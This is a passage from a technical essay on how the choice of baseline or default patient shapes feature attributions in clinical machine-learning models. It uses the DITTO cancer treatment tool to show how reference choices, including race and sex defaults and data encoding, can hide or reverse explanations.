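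They think epidemiologists would rarely compare a 74-year-old man with the general population. They recommend grouping people by meaningful features that nobody can modify, such as age and sex, and using each patient's own group as the background set. To find groups automatically, they ran a clustering algorithm on age and sex alone, with the number of clusters set to eight. One cluster contained 1,137 men aged 62 to 75. The approach resembles Sullivan's worked example, which compared a man with a healthier man of the same age, but it uses many real people of about the patient's age, healthy or not.

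Chen and colleagues also report a numerical test, in which the attributions from the older-male background did substantially better. They replaced each man's features in order of importance, always with the average value among the older men, and measured how quickly the model's output changed. The result confirms that these attributions explain a man's prediction relative to older men. It doesn't show whether a clinician should make that comparison, because the test itself uses older men as the standard.

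Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) balance the background set by outcome in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*. They trained a network to predict death in hospital from 21 measurements, using records of 44,918 intensive-care patients in the public MIMIC-III database. Only 8.8% of the patients died, so a random background set consists mostly of survivors. They worry that this makes the starting point too low for patients who die and exaggerates those patients' attributions, so they used a background set in which half the patients had died.

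As their first evidence, Liu and colleagues plotted the attributions for many patients and marked 14 points that went against the general trend, such as an old patient whose age seemed to protect him. Balancing the background set removed 11 of them, and two more went away when they also balanced the set of patients whose outputs they were explaining. The last was a patient with very high chloride, who they concluded was a real outlier. This is suggestive, but they picked the points by eye. A point that departs from the trend also isn't necessarily a mistake, because in a model with interactions the same age can raise one patient's risk more than another's.

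They also ranked the variables by average attribution and trained new models on only the top few. If the balanced ranking is better, its top variables should predict death better, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The balanced ranking raised this area from 0.733 to 0.747 with three variables and from 0.756 to 0.770 with four. Those were the largest gains, and there were none with 12 or more variables. The 95% interval for the full model runs from 0.814 to 0.841, so a gain of 0.014 is small compared with the uncertainty. Even a better ranking over all patients would be little evidence that the bars for one patient are right.

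Attributions from the unbalanced set are larger for patients who die because these patients differ more from typical survivors, so I would not call the attributions exaggerated. The balanced set compares each patient with a group in which death is as common as survival, which is not true of any hospital ward.

The choice of background can reverse the direction of a bar even when the model uses only one feature. An example is the earlier model that uses only the T category and reproduces the physicians' rates of concurrent chemotherapy in DITTO's records, which are 49%, 75%, 91% and 98% for T1 to T4. With all 536 patients in the background set, the chart starts at 76%, and a T2 tumour lowers the prediction by 1 percentage point. If treated and untreated patients have equal weight, the chart starts at 72%, and the same tumour raises the prediction by 3 percentage points.

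### Starting from a neutral prediction

Some researchers first decide what the model should predict when it has no particular information, and then look for inputs that produce that prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues had already asked for a neutral baseline, but usually many inputs qualify as neutral.

In the invented score, let the neutral output be 0.7. A T2 N2 patient scores 0.7, and so does a T3 N1 patient. The T3 N2 patient gets very different explanations from the two:

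| | T2 N2 | T3 N1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart starts at | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| T category | +0.3 | 0 | +0.15 |
| N category | 0 | +0.3 | +0.15 |

Neutrality fixes the total at 0.3 but not who gets the credit. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, takes this as the reason to average over neutral inputs. In his notation the attribution is

$$A(x) = E\big[\mathrm{IG}(X_0, x) \mid f(X_0) = f_0\big]$$

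where $f_0$ is the neutral output and $X_0$ is a random patient whose output equals it. For a model that predicts a quantity, $f_0$ is the average outcome. For one that predicts a category, it is the overall frequency of each category, and Hentschel then works on the log-odds scale. Hardly any real patient has exactly the neutral output, so his method weights each patient by how close the output is to $f_0$ and then adjusts the weights until the weighted average is exactly neutral. The reference patients are all real, and the developer doesn't have to model how the features are distributed.

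Hentschel treats expected gradients and the mean patient as biased estimates of this quantity. If the average output over all patients is $f_0$, expected gradients divides the right total but may divide it differently among the features. The mean patient can get the total wrong, as in the T1 N0 and T3 N2 example above. This view is useful for seeing how the methods are related, but calling them "biased" assumes that his question is the canonical one. He acknowledges that expected gradients and the mean patient answer different questions.

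Under his definition, the neutral output for the imitation version of the network would be a 76% recommendation to give concurrent chemotherapy, because physicians in DITTO's cohort gave it to 76% of patients. A patient with that output would get no net explanation for a fairly clear recommendation, much like the T2 N2 patient under the typical-patient rule. The neutral output would be lower at a hospital that gives chemotherapy to a smaller share of its patients.

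Others define a neutral prediction as one where the model is undecided. Haug and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to put the baseline on the model's decision boundary. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the prediction that gives every category the same probability, which is 50% for a yes-or-no decision. The method starts at the real input, changes it in small steps so that the prediction moves towards equal probabilities, and adds up the gradients along the way, so no baseline input has to be chosen. In tests on six networks that recognise objects in photographs, it improved most clearly on one measure of attribution quality and was only competitive on the others.

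The sum of a patient's attributions can change sign depending on which definition of neutral is used. If DITTO recommends chemotherapy with 60% confidence, the patient's attributions sum to a negative number when neutral means 76% and a positive one when it means 50%. The 50% definition seems closer to what an oncologist wants to know, which is why the model recommended one treatment over the other. However, following the gradients from a patient record to a 50% prediction will probably produce a patient with a fractional T category, such as 2.3, whom the oncologist can't look up or compare with anyone.

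### The same patient without the disease

A developer can compare a patient with a constructed version of her who is healthy but otherwise unchanged, instead of with other people. Geiger and colleagues do this for medical images. They require a baseline to have little evidence of the disease, look like a plausible patient, and stay close to the real patient. A black image usually fails the last two requirements.

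A perfect healthy version of the image would differ from the patient's only where the disease is, so every other part would match and get an attribution of exactly zero. The same property removes nodal disease from the attribution for a T2 N2 chart, but it is an advantage here because the matching features have nothing to do with the disease. Geiger and colleagues also prove that the upper limit on the error shrinks as the baseline gets closer to the perfect one, though a closer baseline can still do worse in a particular case.

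Two kinds of generative model produced the healthy images. A variational autoencoder compresses the image and adjusts the compressed version until the classifier detects no disease. A diffusion model adds noise to the image, then removes it in a way that steers the result towards healthy images. The diffusion model doesn't use the classifier, so it is less likely to make a meaningless change that only alters the classifier's output.

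The tests used esophageal pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans, with masks marking the diseased region. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell outside that region, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Gullet recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| 50 random training images, averaged attributions | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Mean of all healthy images | 81% | 91% | 83% |
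| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The personal baselines did best on all three, although a blurred copy of the X-ray reached 87%, better than one of them. Healthy-control means, which brain-imaging researchers have used as a default, did much worse on the brain scans than an all-black image. So a healthy reference seems to help mainly when it resembles the patient. When Geiger and colleagues used the difference between the patient and the healthy version as the explanation, without integrated gradients, 87% to 97% of it fell outside the region, because it included every small imperfection in the generated image.

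Even the best baselines put most of the attribution outside the diseased region. The network, rather than the baseline, may be the reason, since it could be using something elsewhere in the image. An accurate attribution would then score badly, because the measure rewards agreement with the mask. That agreement is good evidence of a sensible explanation only if the network uses the same parts of the image as doctors do.

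According to Geiger and colleagues, Duell and colleagues combined integrated gradients with counterfactual baselines for patient records in 2023 but didn't compare them with other baselines. When Geiger and colleagues applied this method to their own images, it did somewhat better than the all-zero baseline on the gullet recordings and X-rays but worse on the brain scans.

A head and neck cancer model has no healthy patients to use as a default, so a developer would have to decide what "without the disease" means. They could keep the patient's own age, sex and tumour site and set the staging to T1 N0. In the invented score, this gives the same staging bars as the lowest-value rule and no bars for anything else. They could also look for the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation. If the hospital gives chemotherapy to everyone who scores above 0.5, the T3 N2 patient needs to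 move down two steps, to T3 N0, T1 N2 or T2 N1. The first gives all the credit (0.6) to the nodes, the second gives it all (0.6) to the tumour, and the third gives 0.25 to each. All three are equally close to the patient, so the developer would need another criterion to choose between them.

### The patient's own earlier state

Hospitals often have a real reference close to the patient, namely the same patient a day earlier. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) uses this reference to explain why a patient's predicted risk of death has gone up. The clinician has already seen the patient and wants to know what has changed.

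One alternative baseline keeps every measurement up to the clinician's last visit and replaces each later value with the last one recorded before the visit. For example, if a patient's temperature was 99°F at noon, 100.1 at one o'clock, 100.2 at two and 100.9 at three, and the clinician last visited at half past one, the baseline is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. The times and kinds of measurement stay the same. This matters because doctors order more tests when they are worried, so the presence of a test alone can raise the predicted risk. Integrated gradients then runs from the baseline to the real sequence, passing through the intermediate temperatures, where the risk may rise steeply.

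Hardt and colleagues trained their model on more than 50,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III. An alert went off when a patient's risk rose by half or more, to at least 20%, between 12 and 24 hours after admission. One intensive-care doctor and two medical students reviewed 40 alerts and judged whether the test results each method picked indicated deterioration. They agreed with 57% of the top three picks from integrated gradients (95% interval 47 to 68), 52% of those from the best statistical methods and 24% of random picks.

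The difference between 57% and 52% is well within the uncertainty. A case that the doctor described in detail is more informative. The risk of death for a patient with presumed sepsis rose from 62% to 86%. One of the statistical methods picked out a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. All three were striking, but the patient had already had a fever, low urine output and 100% oxygen. Integrated gradients also picked out low urine output, along with a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean pressure of 74. Neither pressure would be an emergency in itself, but they had been 72 and 95 for hours, and the drop needed urgent attention. A default patient with fixed blood pressure can't show that these values are low for this person.

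The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, though, because Hardt and colleagues tried integrated gradients with only one baseline. They also used a separate model to trigger the alerts, so the explanations may not describe that model.

Using a patient's own earlier state as the baseline can explain only how her prediction has changed. If her risk was 80% yesterday and is 80% today, her attributions sum to zero. Age and tumour site will hardly ever receive any attribution, because they rarely change between the two states. A patient on her first visit has no earlier state, and DITTO's first decision typically comes then. The method would suit DITTO better after induction chemotherapy, when an oncologist might ask how the tumour's response has changed the case for more chemotherapy.

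### Tests that hide the important features

Haug and colleagues made what they described as a first empirical comparison of common baselines on tabular data. They used five non-clinical datasets, which covered physical activity, credit card fraud, crime in American communities, spam e-mail and reoffending. They combined four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of SHAP, with six kinds of baseline: a constant, an average based on training data, a blurred copy of the case, the case with random noise added, uniformly random values, and the most distant case in the data.

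Haug and colleagues measured the quality of the attributions with an ablation test. They replaced the features that had the largest attributions with random noise and recorded how far the model's accuracy fell. A steep fall means that the attributions had found features the model relies on. On average, the constant, the blurred copy, the added noise and the training average did about equally well as baselines. Uniformly random values and the most distant case often did no better than removing features at random. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data.

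The good result for the constant baseline doesn't support the lowest-value rule. Haug and colleagues rescaled the continuous features, so a row of zeros would be an average case rather than one with the lowest values.

Haug and colleagues' result shows that the baseline can change which features rank highest, and that some baselines pick features the model barely uses. It can't show which default patient gives a clinician the right reasons. With a T2 N2 default, the nodes rank last for every N2 patient, so an ablation test would remove them last. If the model relies on them, its accuracy would fall slowly and the default would score badly. But the ranking correctly describes how an N2 patient differs from a default patient who is also N2. Haug and colleagues warn that ablation tests ignore interactions between features and that their findings may not hold beyond their experiment.

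Chen and colleagues applied similar measures to health data in their test on older men, as did Liu and colleagues in their test on reduced models. More recently, Geiger and colleagues checked whether ablation tests work on medical images. They took the attributions from an all-zero baseline and removed those outside the diseased region. With no false attributions left by construction, the result should have scored very well, but it didn't on any of their three datasets. The network may have been using information outside the marked region, or the altered images may have confused it. They couldn't tell which, so they refused to count ablation results as evidence that an attribution is medically meaningful. Patient records might behave differently, but swapping in random values can produce equally strange patients.

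### The case for one patient

A developer who prefers a single default patient can reply that a clinician can picture a person but not an average of many comparisons. In the running example, the averaged N bar of 0.125 isn't the difference between the oncologist's patient and any one person. The oncologist can check a single default by entering it into the program, but to check an average over 1,000 patients she would need all their records, which the hospital may not be allowed to show her.

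Hentschel argues for averaging but accepts that an audit or a regulatory record may require a single reference that people can inspect. For these cases he suggests the neutral input closest to the average patient. With the invented score, a neutral output of 0.7 and the averages from DITTO's cohort, that input is roughly T2.4 N1.5. It is close to typical, but no doctor could have recorded it because its stages are fractional.

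The reply is weaker when a short description fits the whole background set. "Compared with other men over 60" is as easy to understand as a description of one man, and nobody has to decide whether the default patient smokes. The reply is strongest when the set is a random sample of all patients, who have little in common except the hospital they attended.

A developer with only a few plausible defaults can also show a separate chart for each. For the T3 N2 patient, the N bar is 0.25 compared with T2 N1 and zero compared with T2 N2, while the T bar is 0.25 or 0.3. Two small charts side by side would show the oncologist that the tumour counts for about the same in both comparisons and that the nodes count in only one. Averaging over the defaults hides this difference but gives her one chart to read instead of two.

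## When a feature matches the default: race, sex and reasons that are not shown

With any single default patient, a feature that matches the default gets no bar. Explanations of image models have the same gap. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, study a network that recognises objects in photographs, including a killer whale. With an all-black baseline, integrated gradients assigns no importance to the black parts of the whale, even though they make up much of the animal. Changing the baseline's colour only shifts the problem to parts of the image in the new colour.

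Sturmfels and colleagues also give a medical example, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar of zero would get no attribution, even though it would be fatal.

DITTO's default patient is a white man, and most patients in its records match him on both race and sex. The group percentages in the paper's appendix imply that 489 of the 536 patients were white (91%) and 471 were men (88%), although the main text puts the hospital's patients at about 85% white and 70% male. By the appendix figures, at least 424 patients (79%) must have been white men. Because they match the default, their charts can't show race or sex as a reason, however much the network relies on either.

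This omission is harder to accept for race than for tumour stage. Oncologists expect a model to use the T category, so a missing bar is unlikely to convince them that the model ignores it. With race, they may mainly want to know whether the model uses it at all.

### The race bar in DITTO's first case study

Wentzel and colleagues describe a video session in which a head and neck cancer clinician and a data-mining researcher used DITTO to examine one patient, an African American with a large tumour in a location recorded as "not otherwise specified". The imitation version recommended concurrent chemotherapy. The patient's real physicians had made the same decision, and all the similar patients that DITTO found had also received chemotherapy.

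Most of the waterfall chart made clinical sense. Its most prominent features included spread to the lymph nodes, pathological grade and the T category. But race alone added 33 percentage points to the recommendation, which surprised the clinician.

The group changed only the patient's race, to white, and ran the program again. The network now recommended against concurrent chemotherapy with 73% confidence, so its confidence in the treatment had fallen from above 50% to 27%.

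When the group changed the patient's race to white, the survival estimates also changed. Before the change, only 40% of the similar patients had survived for two years, and none of those who had the treatment had survived for five, although DITTO's own survival model predicted 89% survival. After the change, the similar patients had much higher survival rates. DITTO finds similar patients through the network's internal representation of each case, so race affected which patients it counted as similar.

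The clinician then tried the optimal version, which recommended against concurrent chemotherapy. Race changed its output by less than 1 point. DITTO predicted that the treatment would make a feeding tube 5.9 points more likely and aspiration (breathing food or fluid into the lungs) 3.6 points more likely, without significantly improving tumour control.

Wentzel and colleagues took the session as confirmation that race affects how physicians treat patients. The chart is good evidence that race affects the network's imitation of physicians, but much weaker evidence about the physicians themselves. According to the appendix, the physicians gave concurrent chemotherapy to 374 of the 489 white patients (76%) and 36 of the 47 others (77%). These rates are too close for a simple difference between them to explain the 33 points.

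Similar rates can hide unequal treatment if the groups differ in other ways. Elliott, James and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-sectional Comparison of Disparities by Race Using White vs Hispanic as Reference*, analysed 66,402 referrals for speech therapy in a Southern California health system. Therapy followed 82.0% of referrals for white children and young people and 81.7% of those for Hispanic children and young people. After adjustment for factors such as age, insurance and diagnosis, the odds of therapy were 21% lower for the Hispanic group. Similar chemotherapy rates in Houston could also hide unequal treatment. Or African American patients may have had chemotherapy more often than white patients, while other minority groups had it less often. However, the network had at most 47 patients who were not white to learn from, and a few unusual cases among them could have produced much of the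 effect.

### The same patients with the default reversed

Suppose that being African American adds 33 points to the network's output for every patient, that the output for a white patient with the least disease is 10%, and that this patient's disease adds 17 points. The 10 and the 17 are invented, but they add up to the 27% that the network gave when the group changed the patient's race to white. The table compares the patient with a white patient who has the same disease.

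| | African American patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|
| **White default** | | |
| Chart starts at | 10% | 10% |
| Disease | +17 | +17 |
| Race | +33 | 0 |
| Chart ends at | 60% | 27% |
| **African American default** | | |
| Chart starts at | 43% | 43% |
| Disease | +17 | +17 |
| Race | 0 | −33 |
| Chart ends at | 60% | 27% |

If the default had been African American, the group in the case study would have seen no bar for race and had little reason to test it. The network's use of race would instead have been visible on the charts of all 489 white patients, compared with at most 47 charts under the white default.

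Race also looks like a reason for extra treatment when the default is white, and like a reason for withholding treatment when the default is African American. An oncologist would need to know who benefits from chemotherapy to tell whether the network overtreats one group or undertreats the other, and neither chart shows this. The optimal version recommends against concurrent chemotherapy for almost everyone, so its advice does not establish that the network overtreats one group.

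If race interacts with disease, the default patient's race also changes the other bars. For example, suppose a score is 0.2 at T1 and rises with each T category by 0.1 for white patients and 0.3 for African American patients. An African American patient with a T3 tumour scores 0.8. With a white T1 default, the tumour gets 0.4 and race gets 0.2, whereas an African American T1 default gives the tumour the whole 0.6. The tumour bar of 0.4 is halfway between the effect of a T3 tumour in a white patient (0.2) and in an African American patient (0.6), so it doesn't match the effect in either group. A white T3 patient's tumour bar is 0.2 with the white default, which means that this default reflects the effect of disease more accurately for white patients than for others.

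Kowal (2024), in *Regression with race-modifiers*, finds a related problem in ordinary regression. He modelled the reading scores of 27,638 children in North Carolina and let the effect of racial isolation, a measure of residential segregation, differ by race. With white children as the reference group, the "racial isolation" row of the results table gives the effect for white children only, which is small (−0.013) and not statistically significant. The average effect over all the children, weighted by group size, is −0.032. A reader could easily mistake the first figure for the second and miss a clear disadvantage for Black children.

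### Majority groups as the reference

Sociologists have argued about this choice for regression tables, where each category's coefficient is its difference from a reference category. *Reconsidering the Reference Category* (Johfre and Freese, 2021) examined the tables in several years of two leading journals. The reference category included white people in 92% of the 132 tables with a race variable and was men in 76% of the 230 tables with a gender variable. Only about a fifth of the gender tables stated which category was the reference.

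They object that such tables present the dominant group as normal and everyone else as a deviation from it. Readers may absorb this even from a well-meant comparison. In an experiment they cite, the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" increased gender stereotyping because it treats boys' ability as the standard. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes studies in which students who explained group differences in their own words tended to take the higher-status group as the reference. For example, they explained why women are more liberal, not why men are more conservative. A white male default patient would fit this habit, so a clinician might not notice that someone had chosen that default.

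Johfre and Freese also object that the results are hardest to extract for the people furthest from the reference. In a table with white men as the reference and an interaction between race and gender, a reader can find the prediction for white men without arithmetic, but needs one step for white women or Black men and two for Black women. The reader can still do this arithmetic because the table gives a coefficient for every category. A waterfall chart shows only the patient's own category, so the reader can't work out from a white man's chart what the model would predict if he were Black.

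When the default patient is a white man, a waterfall chart can list race and sex among the reasons for an African American woman's treatment, but it automatically omits them for a white man, even if the model treats him differently because he is a white man. His chart can list only such things as his tumour, nodes and smoking. *Enhancing Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Quantitative Studies* makes a similar criticism of research that it calls "White-centering", which asks how other racial identities influence an outcome but leaves whiteness unexamined.

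*Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage* (Malapally, Methner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 experiments that described the same inequality either as one group's advantage or as the other's disadvantage. The wording can change how people judge and respond to an inequality, but the effects depend on the circumstances. Many outcomes appeared in only one study or gave inconsistent results, and neither wording was generally better at getting people to challenge inequality. In most of the experiments people read short texts, so the results are weak evidence about how the choice of default affects oncologists reading charts. The objection that the default hides information is stronger, because it follows from the algebra.

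The most common group can differ from the socially dominant one. In the health system that Elliott and colleagues studied, 55% of referrals were for Hispanic children and young people and 23% for white ones. DITTO's rule would give that system a Hispanic default patient. This would avoid treating white people as the norm, but Hispanic patients would then have no race bar. Johfre and Freese note that many of their criticisms apply to any rule that makes the largest group the reference, because doing so confuses what is common with what is normal.

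Their own advice partly matches what DITTO does. For ordered categories they recommend the lowest as the reference, as DITTO does for tumour staging. For categories such as race and sex, which have no natural reference, they recommend whichever makes the coefficients positive, because positive numbers are easier to read. In DITTO's records, physicians gave concurrent chemotherapy to 77% of the men and 71% of the women, so under this advice a model that reproduced those rates would have a woman as the default. The case study suggests that she would be white. The default group would still have no bar.

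### What the majority default has in its favour

DITTO's chart did show the network's reliance on race. Without the 33-point bar, the clinician might have accepted a recommendation that agreed with the similar patients and the real physicians. The white default was right for detecting the problem in this patient, but the discovery depended on the choice of case. A patient picked at random from the 536 would have had a 91% chance of being white, and race would then have been missing from the chart for the same network.

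Another argument is that a large reference group gives more stable estimates. *Harnessing Data to Assess Equity of Care by Race, Ethnicity and Language*, which compares care between groups of patients, uses white patients as the reference mainly because they are likely to provide the most data. It rejects the group with the best results as a reference because that group could be very small for some diagnoses. (It also mentions that most of its care teams are white, which has nothing to do with precision.)

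The argument is sound when an analyst compares several small groups, because comparing each with a large group is more precise than comparing them with one another. It doesn't apply to a comparison between just two groups, which is equally uncertain whichever one is the reference. In DITTO's records, the difference in concurrent chemotherapy between white patients and all others has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Almost all of that error comes from having only 47 patients who weren't white, and making them the reference wouldn't change it.

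Group size does matter for the chart's starting point. There may have been no African American woman among the few patients with clear nodes and a small tumour. If so, using such a woman as the default would make every patient's chart start from a guess. This is a better reason for a white male default than the clinicians' intuition, but it is also a reason to doubt the model's recommendations for African American women.

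Users can check whether race matters by changing it in the input form, as the group did. This works for every patient, including those without a race bar. It can also be more informative than the bar. In the score where tumours count more for African American patients, the race bar for the T3 patient is 0.2, but changing that patient's race to white lowers the score by 0.4.

But someone has to think of trying it. The group tested race because its bar was surprisingly long. Nobody would have that prompt if the chart showed only sensible clinical reasons. Sturmfels and colleagues show that a sensible-looking explanation can mislead. They altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of one corner gave away the answer, and a network that recognised the digits relied heavily on that corner. An outline of each digit looked like a better explanation than attributions that correctly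 highlighted the corner. Similarly, a white patient's chart with bars only for nodes, grade and tumour would look more reassuring than the African American patient's, although both come from the same network.

### Ways to show the hidden reason

*Averaging over categories.* A developer could compare each patient with patients of every race, in proportion to their numbers, so that nobody matches the whole reference. Johfre and Freese describe the regression version, which they call a mean contrast, and Kowal uses the same kind of weighting. But Johfre and Freese point out that the largest group influences the average so much that its own coefficient ends up near zero. If being white lowered DITTO's output by 33 points relative to every other group, white patients would get a race bar of −2.9 points and the others would get +30.1. White patients' charts would now show the bar, but most readers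 would ignore it.

Giving white patients and all other patients equal weight would produce bars of −16.5 and +16.5, measured from a mixture that doesn't resemble the hospital's patients. In *Binary contrasts for unordered polytomous regressors* (2022), Johfre and Freese offer another solution, the binary contrast, which compares each category with the average of the others. They recommend it for variables such as region, where a comparison with everyone else may be more useful than a comparison between two regions. In a survey where people rated their own social position from 1 to 10, white respondents were 0.10 above the overall mean but 0.28 above the mean for everyone who wasn't white.

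For DITTO, the binary contrast would give bars of −33 and +33. The drawback is that the default patient's race would depend on the real patient's race, so two patients with the same disease would have charts that start at different points. Some of the groups in the average may also have little meaning. DITTO has an "Other" category for race, and *Taking action to advance the study of race and ethnicity*, guidance from a long-running American study of women's health, says that combining all remaining groups has no valid scientific rationale.

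A background set of similar people, like the older men in Chen and colleagues' example, would have the opposite effect. If every patient were compared with a reference group of the same sex, no patient's chart could show that the model uses sex.

Elliott and colleagues ran their analysis with white and then Hispanic patients as the reference. The odds of getting therapy were 0.79 times those of white patients for Hispanic patients and 0.72 times for Black patients. Relative to Hispanic patients, the odds ratios were 1.26 for white patients, 1.21 for Asian patients and 0.91 for Black patients. Both sets of figures come from the same statistical model, and 1.26 is 1 divided by 0.79, allowing for rounding. But the second set shows an advantage for white and Asian patients that the first presents as a disadvantage for other groups. Elliott and colleagues suggest that researchers consider at least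 two reference groups, chosen to suit the community.

A line of text under a waterfall chart could show how the prediction would change if the patient's race were different. For the African American patient in the invented example, it would read "60%; if white, 27%", and for the white patient, "27%; if African American, 60%". Both patients would see that race matters, and the default patient could stay the same. The clinician wouldn't have to think of testing the effect of race herself. The text would also report the change for this particular patient, without mixing in the default patient's disease.

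Some readers may take the difference as advice. Wentzel and colleagues warn that people who trust the system too much may treat its explanations as a justification for biased reasoning. An oncologist might read that an African American patient would get chemotherapy and an otherwise identical white patient would not, and conclude that race is a medical reason for the difference. Printing the comparison on every chart would expose many more people to that suggestion. The comparison should at least carry a note that the figures describe the model's behaviour and not the effect of race on the disease.

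Before any clinician sees a recommendation, the developers could run the network on all 536 patients, rerun it with only the race changed, and record how far each output moves. This would show whether the 33 points are typical or specific to one patient with an unusual tumour. They could test sex the same way with a few more runs. Because the test examines the network and not the physicians' decisions, the small number of African American patients wouldn't limit how many cases the developers could test, but the outputs for rare combinations would still be unreliable.

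The audit should also compare the recommendations that different groups receive. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a model with two closely related inputs that uses one and ignores the other. If a clinical model ignored race but relied on a closely related input, such as the referring clinic, race would get no bar with any default patient and changing it would have no effect. The recommendations could still differ by race among patients with the same disease. DITTO's records include too few patients for a detailed comparison. Only 65 of the 536 patients were women and 47 weren't white, so if race and sex were unrelated, about six would be women who weren't white.

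## How coding and implausible combinations change the default patient

A model receives the default patient as a row of numbers, like any other patient. DITTO's cohort contains so few women who weren't white that the network's output for them is unreliable. A model's output for the default patient can be unreliable too, because the numbers may describe somebody unlike anyone in the training data. They may also describe somebody the developer never meant to choose.

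### What a row of zeros stands for

Developers often use a row of zeros as the baseline. Whom the zeros describe depends on how the developer prepared the records before training.

Suppose that a network has learned the invented score exactly, and that the hospital has the same mix of T and N categories as DITTO's cohort. The developer could feed the network plain codes, 1 to 4 for the T category and 0 to 3 for the N category. They could also rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1, or standardise it, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. With a row of zeros as the baseline, the T3 N2 patient gets these charts:

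| Preparation | Patient described by zeros | Chart starts at | T category | N category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain codes | T0 N0 | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Scaled to 0–1 | T1 N0 | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Standardised | T2.3 N1.5 | 0.679 | +0.186 | +0.135 |

Every patient's score is the same in all three rows, and so is the program that computes the attributions. But a developer who switches from 0–1 scaling to standardising also changes the default from the lowest-value patient to the mean patient, perhaps without noticing. With plain codes, the default patient is T0, meaning that doctors can't find a primary tumour, and DITTO's cohort has no such patient. The tumour bar is then twice as long as the node bar, because the comparison includes a step from T0 to T1 that was not in the network's training data.

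The remedy is for the developer to specify the default patient in clinical terms, such as T1 N0, and prepare that record the same way as every other patient's. The chart then no longer depends on the scaling, provided the network learns the same score whichever scaling is used.

For categorical variables, the meaning of zero depends on the coding. One-hot coding gives each tumour site its own column, with a 1 for the patient's site and a 0 for the others, so a row of zeros describes a tumour with no site. Many developers drop one of the columns because zeros in all the others already identify the omitted site, and a row of zeros then describes a patient with a tumour at that site. If the developer numbers the sites instead, zero means whichever site happened to get that number.

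DITTO's race variable shows why the coding matters. Wentzel and colleagues use four groups (White, African American/Black, Hispanic and "Other") but code them as "three one-hot variables". One group presumably has no column, and their description of the data doesn't name it. There are several plausible candidates:

- If the developers omitted "White", a row of zeros describes a white patient, as the most-common-value rule requires.
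- If they omitted "Other", which is natural for a leftover group, the zeros describe a patient from that group. White patients could then get a race bar.
- If they let a program drop the first group in alphabetical order, the zeros describe an African American patient. In the earlier example where being African American adds 33 points, the white patient would get a bar of −33 and the African American patient no bar.

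The default patient is white under DITTO's stated rule, so the chart is right as long as the software uses the numbers its own coding assigns to "White". But someone who rebuilt the chart from the paper and entered three zeros could reverse the explanation. The entry for tumour site, "categorical x6", is similarly unclear, because six columns could stand for six sites or seven.

Some inputs have no sensible zero. In *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data*, Pölsterl, Aigner and Wachinger (2021) explain a network that recognises Alzheimer's disease from clinical markers and the shape of the hippocampus, represented as 1,024 points in space. Setting a point's coordinates to zero moves it to the origin, which has no meaning for a hippocampus. They instead replace each point with the matching point on a hull that encloses every hippocampus in the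 data, so all patients share one reference.

For the clinical markers they do use zero, assuming that no marker is "zero-encoded", meaning that zero doesn't already stand for a real value. This assumption is hard to meet. One of their markers is the gene variant APOE4, of which a person can have zero, one or two copies. If the data record the number of copies, zero is a real and rather favourable finding. They also expand age into several columns so that its effect can follow a curve, and zeros in all of those columns may not correspond to any age.

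### Software that fills in the baseline

DITTO computes its attributions with Captum, a library for explaining neural networks. If the developer doesn't supply a baseline, Captum uses zero for every input, and the resulting chart still looks normal. Wentzel and colleagues presumably supplied one, since their rule would rarely produce a row of zeros.

Captum can also report how far the sum of the attributions is from the difference between the two outputs. This helps check the numerical approximation, but it can't reveal that the user forgot to set a baseline, because completeness holds for any baseline, including an impossible one.

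Xplique, the library documented in DEEL-AI's *integrated gradients*, also defaults to 0.0, and its setting takes a single number for all the inputs. A developer therefore can't use it to describe a T1 N0 patient with a tumour at the base of the tongue unless the coding gives that patient the same number in every column.

The SHAP software package requires the developer to supply background data for its usual way of masking tabular features. By default it uses at most 100 of the records, so a developer who passes in DITTO's whole cohort gets a comparison with only 100 of its patients. The background can also be a row of zeros, in which case SHAP treats a missing feature as a zero. The method for decision trees seems to be an exception. According to a forum answer, *why does sagemaker shap require a baseline dataset*, it can use information already stored in the trees instead of background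 data. I would check that against the current version before relying on it.

If the developer doesn't supply a baseline, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify computes one from the developer's data with K-means or K-prototypes, according to AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*. K-means sorts records into clusters and represents each cluster by its average. K-prototypes does the same but uses the most common category for categorical variables. Clarify's default is therefore something like a typical patient, while Captum's is all zeros. For explanations from a model in live use, AWS's *ClarifyShapBaselineConfig* states that the developer must supply the baseline.

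If a hospital moved its model from one toolkit to another and left the same setting blank in both, its default patient could change. AWS also suggests matching the baseline's demographic attributes to the patient's own, to focus the explanation on features that somebody can act on. Doing this for race would remove its bar from every patient's attribution chart.

### From the base of the tongue to the tonsil

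Suppose the default patient has a tumour at the base of the tongue and the real patient has one in the tonsil. If $b$ is the base-of-tongue column and $s$ is the tonsil column, the default is $(b, s) = (1, 0)$ and the patient is $(0, 1)$. Integrated gradients moves along the straight line between them, through the points $(1 - \alpha, \alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the network gets a patient with half a tumour in each place. No training record resembles this input, and it doesn't represent a large tumour that covers both sites.

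Take a model that uses only these two sites and reproduces the physicians' rates of concurrent chemotherapy in DITTO's records, 80% for the base of the tongue and 72% for the tonsil. One way to write it is

$$f = 0.80\,b + 0.72\,s$$

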